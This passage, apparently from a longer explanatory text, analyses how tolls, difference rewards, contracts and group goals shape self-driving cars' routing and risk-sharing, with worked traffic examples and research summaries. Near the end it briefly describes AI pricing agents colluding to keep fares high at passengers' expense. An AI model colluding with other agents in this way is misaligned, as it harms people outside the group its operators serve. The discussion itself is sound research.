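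### Tolls that charge for the delay

A city can create the same incentive without changing the car's software by charging each driver for the delay she causes others. On the four-driver network, a driver on a link with n cars delays the others by a total of 10(n − 1) minutes, so her toll on that link should be worth that much time to her. When everybody uses the shortcut, it takes her 80 minutes plus a toll worth 60, for a total of 140. Switching to an outer route would take 85 minutes plus a toll worth 30, for a total of 115. These totals match those from the difference reward, so she makes the same choice.

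When traffic is heavy enough to treat as a continuous flow, the delay to others is

toll = f × t′(f)

where f is the traffic on the road under the best plan and t′(f) is the rate at which each extra car lengthens the crossing. *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing* (2026) gives this formula and states that drivers who then minimise time plus toll will produce the lowest total travel time. Economists call it a *marginal-cost toll*.

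For example, crossing Pigou's bridge takes as many minutes as there are cars on it, so t′ is 1, and the best plan puts five of the ten drivers on the bridge. The toll should then be worth 5 minutes. A driver on the bridge spends 5 minutes crossing and pays a toll worth another 5, which matches the 10 minutes on the freeway, so no driver has a reason to switch.

No driver gains from the toll until the city spends the money. Before the toll, everyone took 10 minutes. Afterwards, drivers on the freeway still take 10, and drivers on the bridge take 5 and pay the equivalent of another 5. The group saves 25 minutes, but the tolls are also worth 25 minutes, so the whole benefit goes to whoever collects them. Drivers therefore have good reason to care how a city uses the revenue.

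*Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017) points out that the formula requires exact knowledge of how many people want to travel, and that a wrong estimate gives the wrong toll. On Pigou's roads, a fixed toll happens to work at any level of traffic. With only three drivers, for example, the bridge would cost 3 minutes plus 5, which is still less than the freeway, so all three would rightly use it. Most networks are less forgiving. On the four-driver network, a fixed toll on each of the two links that slow with traffic gives these results:

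| Toll on each link, in minutes' worth | Total travel time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 320 |
| 4 | 320 |
| 10 | 270 |
| 20 | 260 |

A toll of 4 raises money but doesn't change drivers' routes, because reaching B through A still costs at most 44, less than the direct link's 45. Psarou and colleagues cite work by Sharon and others that also found that tolls set too low can leave traffic no better than having no toll.

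### Changing the car or changing the price

Wolpert and Tumer treat tolls as a special case of giving each agent a new goal. This is mathematically right, but the two methods differ in practice. A difference reward changes the goal of a car's software, so it affects only cars whose makers adopt it. A toll leaves that goal alone and changes what each choice costs, so it also affects human drivers and cars whose makers care only about their own passengers. A toll affects a self-driving car only if the car's software counts money as well as travel time, and a taxi company has good reason to make sure it does.

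Tolls also need less information. The toll authority has to know how much traffic each road carries and how steeply delay rises, while a difference reward requires an estimate for every car. But tolls need a central manager to set and collect them. David Parkes, a Harvard professor who worked on rewards for groups of AI systems, drew on mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested players to a chosen result. *Training Artificial Intelligence to Compromise* (Conn, 2016) explains that this theory normally assumes such a manager, who oversees the whole system, and that separate machines may not have one.

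The methods also distribute the benefit differently. In the example with 4,000 drivers, the best plan sends 500 people through the shortcut in 45 minutes and everyone else along the outer routes in 67.5. With difference rewards, those 500 get a much faster trip without paying for it. The marginal-cost toll charges drivers the equivalent of 22.5 minutes for each link that slows with traffic. Drivers on the shortcut use two of these links and the others use one, so time and tolls add up to the equivalent of 90 minutes for everyone. This gives nobody a reason to envy the drivers on the shortcut, but the quick trips go to those most willing to pay.

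### New York's congestion charge

New York began charging drivers to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street on 5 January 2025. Most cars pay $9 at peak times. *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* (2026) calls the toll the largest direct test of such pricing in the United States so far, and notes that traffic fell by more than 10% after similar schemes began in Stockholm, Milan, London and Singapore.

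The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the scheme and receives the money, reports a similar result. According to the MTA's *Less Traffic, Better Transit*, 27 million fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year, a reduction of 11%. Speeds inside the zone rose by 4% on weekdays and 6.2% at weekends, and use of public transport grew by 7%, as Trains' *New York, MTA say first year of congestion pricing is a success* (2026) reports. Speeds rose much more at the crossings into the zone. CiTTi Magazine's *New York congestion pricing cuts Manhattan traffic by 11% in first year* gives peak-time increases of up to 51% in the Holland Tunnel and 24.7% in the Lincoln Tunnel.

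The time saved varies widely between drivers. At 7 miles an hour, a 4% increase in speed saves about 40 seconds on a two-mile trip, which few people would pay $9 for. But the MTA says some drivers save up to 15 minutes each way. A driver who saves half an hour on a round trip benefits from paying the charge if she values her time at more than $18 an hour.

Estimates of the effect on speed vary. *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes* (2026) cites early evidence of a 15% increase in speed in the zone, almost four times the MTA's weekday figure. The estimates may cover different streets, hours or months. The fall in traffic seems better established because it is large and matches what happened in other cities.

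Researchers at Cornell found no evidence that the charge had moved emissions to neighbouring areas in its first six months, according to Streetsblog NYC's *How Congestion Pricing Proved the Haters Wrong* (2026). Many people had feared that it would push traffic and pollution into other boroughs. The researchers suggest that haulage firms made fewer trips into the zone or travelled at quieter times.

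6sqft's *One year of congestion pricing in NYC, 27 million fewer vehicles* (2026) reports that the charge has stayed in place so far despite nearly a dozen lawsuits, and should rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031. The federal government tried to end it, but a court's preliminary injunction in May 2025 kept it in force while the case continued, according to the MTA's *Governor Hochul Highlights Success of Congestion Pricing*.

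New York's results show that drivers respond to a price, but they don't test the marginal-cost formula, because a driver pays for crossing a boundary however far she then drives and however crowded the streets are. Much of the benefit probably also comes from people making fewer car trips rather than taking better routes for the same trips.

This design would suit robotaxis poorly, because a car that paid only on entry would have no reason to stop circling once inside. A charge per mile would be little better on the most congested streets, where a circling car covers very few miles in an hour. A marginal-cost toll would rise with congestion, making circling most expensive on the streets where it did the most harm.

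### What a toll costs rich and poor

A $2.50 toll on Pigou's bridge is equivalent to 5 minutes for someone who values a minute at 50 cents. A lawyer who values a minute at $2 will pay it. A cleaner who can spare only 10 cents a minute will take the freeway, even if she could lose her job for arriving late. The toll puts the right number of cars on the bridge, but who drives them depends on what people can pay, which doesn't reliably reflect how much they need the time.

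*Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (2026) gives an example in which people can travel or stay at home. Without a toll, half of them travel. With a marginal-cost toll, only the third who value the trip most travel, which is the best outcome by the paper's measure. We can reproduce these figures by assuming that people value the trip at amounts spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that its cost in delay equals the share who travel. The toll then raises the total benefit from 0.125 to 0.167, but the travellers' benefit after paying it falls to 0.056. The other 0.111 is toll revenue. If the amounts people would pay depend partly on their wealth, the toll could raise the measured benefit by removing many poor travellers from the road.

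One response is to charge people differently. *Congestion Pricing for Efficiency and Equity* (2024), which applies its theory to the San Francisco Bay Area, proves that tolls that vary by type of traveller can produce the best amount of traffic and the best mix of travellers on each road. But to give poorer drivers a discount, the authority has to know who they are. Another response is to spend the revenue on people who lose out. New York spends its toll revenue on public transport, which helps people who switch to the subway but does less for a driver with no good alternative. A difference reward avoids the problem of unequal wealth if it counts everybody's minutes equally and charges nobody.

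### Contracts between learning agents

Drivers could also pay one another directly. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let learning agents agree on contracts before they act. One agent proposes a rule for transferring reward, such as giving another agent some reward for each piece of rubbish it removes from a river. If every other agent accepts, the rule binds them all for the rest of the game. The agents can still act as they like, but the contract changes their rewards. The transfers always add up to zero, so the contract itself adds no reward.

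We can apply this to the two merges where the cars swap roles. Suppose the contract requires a car that drives on to pay the other car the equivalent of 2 seconds. If both drive on, the payments cancel.

| | The other car yields | The other car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| This car yields | 5 | 1 |
| This car drives on | 4 | 0 |

Yielding is now better by one second whatever the other car does. Both cars would accept the contract, because each saves 5 seconds with it and none without it. Letting agents give each other rewards without a binding agreement doesn't have this effect. Christoffersen and colleagues cite a proof that such rewards can't change a game's equilibria, since an agent that has already received the benefit has no reason to give a reward in return.

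They prove that if agents can observe everything and may choose from a wide enough range of contracts, every equilibrium that excludes empty threats gives the highest possible total reward. But the agent that proposes the contract can keep the whole gain. At a single merge, car B could offer A just enough to cover its lost second and keep almost all of the other 5. If A made the proposal instead, it could demand nearly all of B's 6 seconds. A yields in both cases, and only the division changes. The guarantee no longer holds if several agents can make proposals, because an agent may act badly at first to get a better offer later.

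In one of their tests, which is close to real traffic, an ambulance approaches a merge behind a group of slower cars. The ambulance loses 100 points for each step of delay, while each car loses only 1. It can offer a contract that gives points to cars that are behind it when it passes the merge and takes points from those still in front. In groups of two, four and eight vehicles, the contracts worked about as well as having one controller drive every vehicle, and much better than letting each vehicle learn selfishly.

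This shows that learning agents can find and use a good contract, at least when the researchers have designed the possible terms by hand. It is a less convincing model for real ambulances, because the law already requires drivers to make way and few people would want a patient's survival to depend on what the ambulance service could pay. In a simulation, the transfer is a number added to each agent's score, but between cars with different owners it would have to be money, so the cleaner would again be at a disadvantage.

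The need for unanimous consent is another obstacle. The four drivers could each save 15 minutes by agreeing to stay off the shortcut, but if one refused, they would all stay at 80 minutes, and a city has far more drivers to persuade. A toll doesn't need each driver's agreement. Contracts seem more practical between a few taxi companies whose cars meet thousands of times a day, since the companies could agree on terms once and pay the balance every month.

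## Choosing the group's goal

Difference rewards, tolls and contracts can get drivers to improve whatever score a city chooses for the group. So far that score has been total travel time, under which a plan that saves one driver 24 minutes ranks above a plan that saves two drivers 6 minutes each. Many people would disagree with that ranking. Total travel time also leaves out crashes, emissions and everyone who isn't travelling.

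### Four rules and four answers

Suppose a city can retime the lights at a junction in four ways. The table gives invented figures for how many minutes a week each plan would save one driver on the main road and one on the side road. It also gives each plan's score under four rules. The last rule adds the two savings and subtracts half the gap between them.

| Plan | Main-road driver | Side-road driver | Sum | Smaller saving | Product | Sum less half the gap |
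|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 0 | **24** | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| B | 20 | 2 | 22 | 2 | 40 | **13** |
| C | 12 | 4 | 16 | 4 | **48** | 12 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 12 | **6** | 36 | 12 |

Each rule favours a different plan. The sum is highest under A, which saves the side-road driver no time. D is best for whoever gains least, although it saves only half as many minutes in total as A. The product, which comes from John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining, is highest under C. It rises when one person's gain grows by a larger factor than the other's shrinks. Moving from B to C doubles the side-road driver's saving and cuts the main-road driver's by 40%, so the product rises by a fifth (2 × 0.6 = 1.2).

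With a penalty for inequality, the option that scores best depends on the penalty's weight. A scores best when the weight is below a third, B when it is between a third and five ninths, and D when it is higher. C never scores best. At a weight of exactly 1, the score for two drivers is twice the smaller saving, so the rule is the same as helping whoever gains least. At a weight above 1, the city could improve its score by holding the main-road driver at a red light for no reason, because narrowing the gap would count for more than the time he lost.

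How we measure the gains also affects the rules' results differently. Suppose a minute matters four times as much to the side-road driver, perhaps because she loses pay when she is late. The sum is then highest under D instead of A, but the product is still highest under C, because multiplying one person's gains by four multiplies every product by four. The product is therefore attractive when we can't compare what a minute is worth to different people. But the product, like the penalties for harm, needs a baseline. If another scheme was already going to save the main-road driver 5 of those minutes, his gains from the new lights are 5 minutes smaller, and B has the highest product (15 × 2 = 30, against 28 for C).

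Helping the worst-off person is ambiguous too, because the city could compare either journey times or savings. If the main-road driver spends 60 minutes a week on this trip and the side-road driver spends 20, comparing journey times favors A, which shortens the main-road driver's trip most. Comparing savings can lead to D instead.

### Scoring each day or the average day

Suppose one setting of the lights saves the main-road driver 10 minutes and the side-road driver nothing, a second setting does the reverse, and the city alternates between them daily. The product of the two drivers' savings is 0 every day, but each driver saves 5 minutes a day on average, and the product of those averages is 25.

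*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) describes the same choice for a commuter who weighs time against money. Someone with a monthly travel budget who has to be on time three days out of four can judge the month as a whole, but someone who must never be late has to judge every trip. A plain sum gives the same answer either way. For the other three rules, the city has to decide whether unfairness on Monday is acceptable if Tuesday makes up for it.

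Their example also shows why time may be the wrong thing to add up. Two commuters can each take a taxi, which costs 20 and takes 10 minutes, or a train, which costs 5 and takes 30. If both take the taxi, they split the fare. Total travel time is lowest when they share the taxi, but a commuter who values a minute at less than 0.25 would rather take the train, because sharing costs her 5 more and saves 20 minutes.

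### Harsanyi's argument for adding

John Harsanyi published the best-known argument for the sum in 1955. He assumed that each person's choices between risky options are consistent enough for us to give every outcome a number, her utility, such that she prefers the option with the higher average utility. He assumed the same consistency for the group. He also assumed that if every member is indifferent between two options, so is the group. From these assumptions he proved that the group's score must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, apart from a constant:

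W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …

The product breaks these assumptions. Suppose a city can either save two drivers 5 minutes each or toss a coin to decide which one saves 10 minutes while the other saves nothing. If each driver cares only about her average saving, both are indifferent between the two plans. But the product of their savings is 25 under the certain plan and 0 however the coin lands, so a city that maximised the average product would prefer the certain plan even though neither driver does.

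The theorem doesn't fix the weights, so it is compatible with counting one person's interests ten times as much as another's. The sum is also of utilities, not minutes, so it already favours sharing if each further minute matters less to people than the one before. For instance, if utility is the square root of the minutes saved, B has the highest sum. If utility is the logarithm, adding utilities ranks the plans in the same order as multiplying minutes, and C is best.

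Some people also reject the assumption about the group. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a society may reasonably care how it reaches a result. If two cars arrive at a junction together and have the same amount to lose, a weighted sum with equal weights is the same whether the city always favours one of them or tosses a coin. Most drivers would think the coin fairer, which seems a good reason not to treat the theorem as conclusive.

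### When the group has only rankings

Harsanyi assumes that a group knows how strongly each member feels, while Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem is about groups that know only how each member ranks the options. Suppose a city has to route through traffic down one of three streets, and the residents of each street vote as a bloc.

| Residents of | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
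| High Street | Mill Lane | Park Road | High Street |
| Mill Lane | Park Road | High Street | Mill Lane |
| Park Road | High Street | Mill Lane | Park Road |

On two of the three streets, residents prefer Mill Lane to Park Road; on two, they prefer Park Road to High Street; and on two, they prefer High Street to Mill Lane. Majority voting therefore never settles on a street, because a majority always prefers another one.

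Arrow proved that this kind of problem is not limited to one voting rule. He required a rule to turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. The only rules that meet all these conditions give one person the final say whenever she has a preference.

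All four rules in the traffic-light example avoid Arrow's theorem because they use minutes, which we can compare between people, unlike rankings. The theorem is also less of a problem when the options lie along a line, as tolls do. If each voter has an ideal toll and always prefers a toll closer to it, majority voting gives a consistent answer, which is the middle voter's ideal toll.

### When people can misreport what they want

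A city that doesn't know how much time each plan would save people may have to ask them, and they may not answer truthfully. If the city wants to help whoever gains least, it will choose D. The main-road driver could change that choice by claiming that D would save him only one minute. The city would then choose C, which would save him 12 minutes instead of 6.

If the group's goal is the sum, the city can discourage exaggeration by charging anyone whose report changes the plan for the loss to everybody else, much as a marginal-cost toll does. If the side-road driver exaggerated to get D instead of A, she would save 6 minutes but pay the equivalent of the 18 minutes that the main-road driver lost.

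Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that, under certain conditions, honest reporting is everyone's best policy, whatever the others report, only if the city maximises a weighted sum of the values people report, possibly with a fixed bonus for some options. The conditions are that the city has at least three options and might choose any of them, that it can charge or pay people money, and that it can't rule out any set of values in advance. Kwon and colleagues cite this as a strong negative result for designers who want a different group goal.

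But a city that can measure travel times doesn't have to ask people about them. If it knows that people differ only in how much they value a minute, many more rules encourage honesty. The theorem also applies to people who keep their preferences private, but a simulator has direct access to a trained car's reward. Kwon and colleagues rely on this access when they try out goals that are not weighted sums.

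### Who belongs to the group

None of the theorems determines whose interests count. At the merge with ten cars close behind, yielding adds 11 seconds of delay in total and saves car B's passenger only 6. If B is a bus with 40 people on board, yielding saves them 240 person-seconds. A city will therefore let the bus in if it adds up the delay of people, but not if it adds up the delay of vehicles.

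A goal that counts only drivers can favour a change that increases total waiting time. Suppose a longer green light saves 30 drivers 5 seconds each but makes 10 pedestrians wait 20 seconds longer. This is a gain of 150 seconds if only drivers count, but a loss of 50 seconds if pedestrians count too. Similarly, the altruistic cars at the motorway merge that shared only one another's rewards still left a human driver stranded in most episodes.

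Residents are harder to include because they lose quiet and safety rather than travel time. In the example with 4,000 drivers, sending 500 of them through the shortcut saves 1,250 minutes in total, or about 19 seconds per driver. Suppose the shortcut runs past 300 people's homes. If each of them would give up more than about four minutes a day to avoid the noise and danger, closing it is better for the group as a whole. Somebody has to decide how many minutes the noise and danger are worth, and a city that refuses to do so in effect gives the residents' losses no weight.

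The sum of travel times also counts every new trip as a loss. With the shortcut closed, a fifth driver adds 95 minutes to the total, including her own trip. If reaching her destination is worth more than that to her, the group gains, but this shows up only if we count what trips are worth as well as how long they take. Using the average travel time wouldn't help, since it would also rise, from 65 minutes to 71.

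### Which targets reward sharing can reach

Once a city has chosen a goal, the cars have to be able to learn it. Kwon and colleagues tested this for reward sharing, using the game where two players each pick a number between 0 and 1. A higher number helps the other player and hurts the player who picks it. They examined which pairs of numbers the players could settle on if each took on part of the other's loss.

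Suppose player 2 takes on a share a of player 1's loss, player 1 takes on a share b of player 2's, and each keeps the rest of its own. Each player's best choice is then

x₁ = b / (1 − a + b) and x₂ = a / (1 − b + a)

Both numbers are below ½ if a + b is less than 1, and both are above ½ if it is more than 1. The players can therefore both be fairly selfish or both fairly generous, but no way of sharing makes one generous and the other selfish.

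This limit comes from conserving the total loss. If the designer leaves some loss out of the calculation, which Kwon and colleagues call "money burning", the players can reach any pair of numbers. For example, to get x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.8, each player can take half of player 1's loss and an eighth of player 2's. The remaining three quarters of player 2's loss is assigned to neither player. Player 2 ends up with a loss of 1.28 and player 1 with 0.08, so a designer should have a good reason for choosing such a target.

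In the experiments, the agents used D3C, the method in which they adjust the shares themselves. They reached the targets that the theory allowed. When a target was out of reach, they came fairly close, though less so the further it was from a reachable one. The researchers had hoped to change the agents' original goals only slightly, but penalising changes to the weights pulled the agents back towards selfish play, which worsened both the group's score and the agents' own results.

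Sharing also has no effect on agents that already have identical goals, because any mixture of identical losses is the same loss. If a city had rewarded every car for reducing total travel time, it couldn't use sharing to redirect them towards lower emissions and would have to write a new reward.

### Four goals for four drivers

Kwon and colleagues then tried four group goals on the small network with the shortcut: the lowest total travel time, the most equal travel times, a combination of these two with equal weight, and the lowest carbon dioxide emissions. They measured inequality by how far each driver's time was from the average. They calculated emissions using an artificial rule in which trees along each route cancelled out some of its cars. The shortcut route had two trees, and each of the others had one.

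Equality alone is a poor goal here, because inequality is zero whether everyone takes 65 minutes or everyone takes 80. Emissions summed over the three routes are zero when two cars take the shortcut and one takes each outer route. Those trips take 270 minutes in total, 10 more than the minimum but 50 fewer than at the selfish equilibrium.

Across ten runs, the agents did best on inequality, emissions and the combined goal when they trained for the goal being measured. When they improved equality and emissions, their own travel times increased. Travel time, however, was lower when they trained for time and equality together than when they trained for time alone.

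Kwon and colleagues suggest that the equality term helped the agents settle on the best solution. The arithmetic supports this:

| Drivers on the shortcut | Total minutes | Inequality | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 0 | 260 |
| 1 | 265 | 35 | 300 |
| 2 | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| 3 | 295 | 22.5 | 317.5 |
| 4 | 320 | 0 | 320 |

The even split is only 5 minutes better in total time than having one driver on the shortcut, a difference a learning agent could easily miss. Counting inequality as well raises the difference to 40.

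This works because the fastest outcome on this network also gives every driver the same travel time. In the version with 4,000 drivers, the lowest total travel time requires 500 people to get home 22.5 minutes sooner than everyone else. The combined goal would keep those 500 off the shortcut, so everyone would take 65 minutes instead of an average of 64.7. Equality adds only about 0.3 minutes to the average trip here, but it could add much more on other networks.

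### Seven agents and a dirty river

The same researchers ran a harder test called Clean Up, in which seven agents earn rewards by eating apples in an orchard. The apples grow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier, and stop growing when it gets too dirty. Cleaning the river earns no reward, so selfish agents leave it to the others and they all end up with few or no apples.

Agents that all maximised the group's total reward solved this, but two or three of them cleaned constantly while the others ate. Agents that used D3C to pursue total reward plus equality collected about as much and shared it far more equally. Agents that pursued only equality achieved it but harvested few apples. D3C agents that pursued only total reward also harvested few apples, which is odd because D3C was designed for that goal. The benefit of adding equality may therefore depend largely on how D3C learns.

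The researchers also put the trained agents among unfamiliar programs, some of which never cleaned and some of which took turns. The agents trained for total reward plus equality had the highest average score. They did slightly better than agents trained directly in those situations, although the researchers can't be sure the directly trained agents had finished learning. The researchers suspect that the equality term taught the agents to take turns, which helps when they are placed with unfamiliar programs. The main comparison rests on only three training runs, so the result is promising but still uncertain.

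### Dividing the risk of a crash

Later trips can make up for a few minutes a driver loses today, but they can't make up for an injury. Whenever a car chooses how much room to leave a cyclist or an oncoming lorry, it divides a small risk between its own passenger and the other road user. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that makes this division explicit.

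The planner generates many possible paths and estimates each person's risk on each path by multiplying the probability of a collision by the expected harm. The estimate of harm comes from American crash data and depends on speed, mass, the angle of impact and the part of the vehicle hit. It ignores age, gender and other personal characteristics. The planner then combines four principles:

risk cost = w₁ × average risk + w₂ × inequality of risk + w₃ × worst possible harm − w₁ × allowance for responsibility

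Inequality is the average difference in risk between pairs of people. The third term measures how bad the worst crash would be, however unlikely. The last term gives less weight to people who create the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule. A fifth principle sets a maximum acceptable risk. The car may take a path above that limit only if it has no alternative, so it stays behind a group of cyclists if overtaking them would exceed the limit.

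Suppose, with invented figures, that a car can pass a cyclist closely, with a risk of 1 to its passenger and 9 to the cyclist, or move towards the oncoming lane, with a risk of 6 to each of them. The close pass has a lower average risk (5 against 6) but a larger gap between the two people's risks (8 against 0). If the goal gives equal weight to reducing the average and reducing the gap, the car moves out. This raises the combined risk from 10 to 12 but splits it equally. People who care most about the number of injuries would object to that, while those who think a cyclist shouldn't bear nine tenths of the danger would not.

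As printed, the formula divides the total risk by the number of people but does not divide the total reduction for responsibility. With four people involved, the car could then lower its score by endangering anyone whose responsibility was above a quarter. Geisslinger and colleagues say that the responsibility term should never make the car seek to harm anyone, so they presumably meant to divide both.

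In 2,000 simulated scenarios, they compared their planner with a selfish one and with one that ignored risk. Across the 100 highest risks for each group, their planner kept the car's own risk close to the selfish planner's while lowering the risk to other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists. But in the simulated crashes, pedestrians and cyclists suffered similar harm under both planners. There were few crashes, so this doesn't show that the method fails, but the evidence for it comes mostly from the planner's own risk estimates. The researchers also left the responsibility principle out of the test because the other road users didn't react to the car.

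### Risk from the other person's side

A car can also misjudge other people's risk because it estimates that risk from its own position. When it cuts in from a driver's blind spot, it may detect plenty of room, but the driver doesn't know it is coming. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, point out that Geisslinger and colleagues' planner estimates everybody's risk from the car's viewpoint. They also cite a published criticism that some of the planner's principles can directly oppose each other.

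One planner for self-driving cars estimates how uncertain other drivers are about what the car will do. In 683 simulated scenarios, it minimised the car's own risk, other people's risk, or the average of the two. Compared with minimising only the car's own risk, minimising the average raised that risk by 7.5–8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4–22.3%. Minimising only other people's risk gave the highest overall risk. At one T-junction, the car turned in front of an approaching vehicle when minimising only its own risk, but waited for the vehicle to pass when minimising the average.

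A planner should do well on the quantity it minimises, but it is useful to know that the car is only slightly worse off. The researchers had to set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because good models of it don't exist yet. They also left out the risk that other road users pose to one another.

### Ranking goals instead of adding them

All these formulas need weights, and it is hard to say how many seconds of delay are worth a one-in-a-million chance of injury. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues avoid some of these comparisons by ranking rules instead of weighting them (*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, 2019). They developed the method for nuTonomy's self-driving cars, when the company was owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv.

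Each rule scores a path by how badly the path breaks it, such as by the time spent above the speed limit. One path is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a more important rule. If a car can avoid an obstacle only by crossing a double line, it crosses the line, because avoiding collisions ranks higher. The designer can leave some rules unranked, and can combine rules of equal rank into a weighted sum.

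Ranking the rules strictly resembles the dictatorship in Arrow's theorem, because the top rule decides every case in which it isn't tied. A dictator would be unacceptable among people but is much less alarming among rules, since few passengers want their comfort weighed against somebody's life. Among lower-ranked rules, though, a strict order can produce silly results. If staying in lane ranked above avoiding delay to others, a car behind a parked van would hold up a hundred drivers rather than put one wheel over the line.

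Even the order of the highest-ranked rules can change what the car does. In one of Censi and colleagues' tests, two vehicles suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane, and the car couldn't stop in time. When all collisions ranked equally, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit at a lower speed. When avoiding collisions that were its own fault took priority over avoiding others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving against traffic, which protects the company from liability but makes the crash harder.

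The company's working software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ranked groups. They argue that regulators, rather than engineers, should set the priorities for safety and liability after a public debate. Geisslinger and colleagues also want a social consensus on their weights, but they would leave room for individual choice. Individual choice seems unwise for dividing risk because, as they note, passengers have an incentive to ride in cars that protect them no matter the harm to others.

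### Agents that serve different people

Even with an agreed rule, a car's score may not reflect its passenger's wellbeing. Sourbut and colleagues study this problem in delegation games, where each person hands her decisions to a machine. They separate goals from ability in both control and cooperation. Control can fail because a car has the wrong goal for its passenger or pursues the right one badly, and cooperation can fail because two cars have conflicting goals or don't coordinate even though their goals are compatible.

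Their main result puts a limit on how far people can fall short of the best total they could reach:

shortfall ≤ mismatched goals + r × (cars' own mistakes + failed cooperation) + mismatched scales

The factor r converts the cars' scores into the passengers'. The last term matters most when a city chooses a goal, because it can be large even when every car ranks outcomes as its passenger does. At the merge, yielding delays A's passenger by 1 second and saves B's passenger 6. Suppose A's manufacturer subtracts 1 point for each second of delay and B's subtracts only 0.1. Yielding then lowers A's score by 1 point and raises B's by 0.6, so if both cars maximise the sum of their scores, A will not yield. A city that adds up the scores of cars from different manufacturers must therefore put them on a common scale first.

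Conflicts of interest set a further limit that skill can't remove. In the example of the autobahn and the beachfront road, only one car can have the autobahn to itself, and a group goal can only determine which one.

In small random games, Sourbut and colleagues found that people did better as each of the four factors improved, and that well-matched goals mattered more than ability. They also found goals much easier to estimate from data than ability. To judge how well agents cooperate, we have to know what they could have achieved, which we may never see.

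Their model gives each person one agent, which is too simple for a robotaxi that serves both a passenger and a company. It may fit personal assistants better, such as programs that book meetings or negotiate prices for their owners. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report led by Lewis Hammond, who also worked on delegation games, sorts failures among such agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Collusion is cooperation that harms people outside the group. For example, two pricing programs that learn to keep fares high serve both their owners well, so the result would count as an improvement under a group goal that includes only the owners. The passengers' losses count only if the designer includes passengers in the group.

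## Cooperative cars among self-interested drivers

Suppose a city wants to minimize total travel time, and some manufacturers build cars that pursue this goal. For many years, those cars would share the road with human drivers and with self-driving cars whose makers care only about their own passengers. The cooperative cars might save other people a lot of time, or they might take slower routes without helping anyone. On some road networks, they would increase total travel time.

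### How selfish drivers absorb the gain

Pigou's bridge and freeway show how this can happen. The bridge takes as many minutes as there are cars on it, and the freeway always takes 10. With 15 selfish drivers, ten take the bridge, five take the freeway, and everybody spends 10 minutes. The best plan would put only five on the bridge, cutting total travel time from 150 minutes to 125. The table shows what happens as cooperative cars replace selfish ones.

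| Cooperative cars | Cars on the bridge | Minutes by the bridge | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 150 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 150 |
| 6 | 9 | 9 | 141 |
| 8 | 7 | 7 | 129 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 125 |
| 15 | 5 | 5 | 125 |

The first five cooperative cars don't reduce total travel time. They take the freeway to keep the bridge clear, but selfish drivers move from the freeway to the bridge and fill the space. With six cooperative cars, no selfish drivers are left on the freeway to do this, so the bridge gets faster and total travel time falls by 9 minutes. With ten, the number of cars on the bridge minimizes total travel time, so more cooperative cars don't reduce it further.

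In *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, Yi and Wei (2026) studied this problem on more general networks. In their model, human drivers minimise their own travel time, while self-driving cars minimise everybody's total travel time and so choose routes as if they were paying a marginal-cost toll.

They prove that the total cannot rise if no route has more human drivers than it had before the cooperative cars arrived. In that case the cooperative cars have only replaced human drivers, without pushing any onto other routes. This condition always holds where every trip passes through the same points in the same order and drivers choose only between parallel roads from one point to the next.

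Cooperative cars have no effect if every route takes equally long when empty and delay on every road grows with the same power of traffic. For example, suppose one road takes 10 minutes plus one minute per car, and another takes 10 minutes plus two minutes per car. Thirty selfish drivers split 20 and 10, so that both roads take 30 minutes. This split also has the lowest total travel time, so cooperative cars cannot reduce it.

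### Thresholds at a motorway junction

Wang, He and Li (2026), in *When Altruism Meets Autonomy*, found a similar pattern in lane choice. They modelled a stretch of motorway where an entrance is followed closely by an exit, so vehicles joining and leaving must cross paths. A driver going straight on in the outer lane can stay there among the merging vehicles or move to the inner lane, where she slows others down. In the cases they analysed, too many selfish drivers moved to the inner lane.

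Researchers fitted the costs of each choice to 415 runs of a traffic simulator and checked the predictions against another 320. They then added centrally controlled self-driving cars that minimise total delay. In their numerical example, total delay stayed the same until these cars made up about 60% of the drivers with a choice of lane. Below that share, more of the cooperative cars stayed in the outer lane, but selfish drivers took advantage by moving to the inner one. Once the share passed about 60%, total delay fell to its lowest level at about 70% and stayed there.

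The 60% refers only to through traffic in the outer lane, so it would be a smaller share of all vehicles. When social value orientation varied among both the human drivers and the self-driving cars, the improvement began at about 75%. There can then be several flat stretches, each caused by one type of driver that is indifferent between the two lanes and offsets what the others do.

These thresholds come from a model of free-flowing traffic, which Wang and colleagues say may not fit queues, so we shouldn't expect real motorways to improve at exactly 60%. But the flat stretches matter when planning a trial, because one with 10% cooperative cars could show no benefit even if 70% would work very well.

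### When cooperative cars raise the total

Yi and Wei also give an example in which a few cooperative cars make traffic worse. They take a network like the one in Braess's paradox and add a direct road from start to finish. In the table, f is the share of all traffic using a link. The model has no time units, so we can read the numbers as minutes.

| Link | Minutes to cross |
|---|---|
| S to A | 1 + 10f |
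| A to E | 8 + 5f |
| S to B | 7 + 2f |
| B to E | 1 + 5f |
| A to B (the shortcut) | 1 + 3f |
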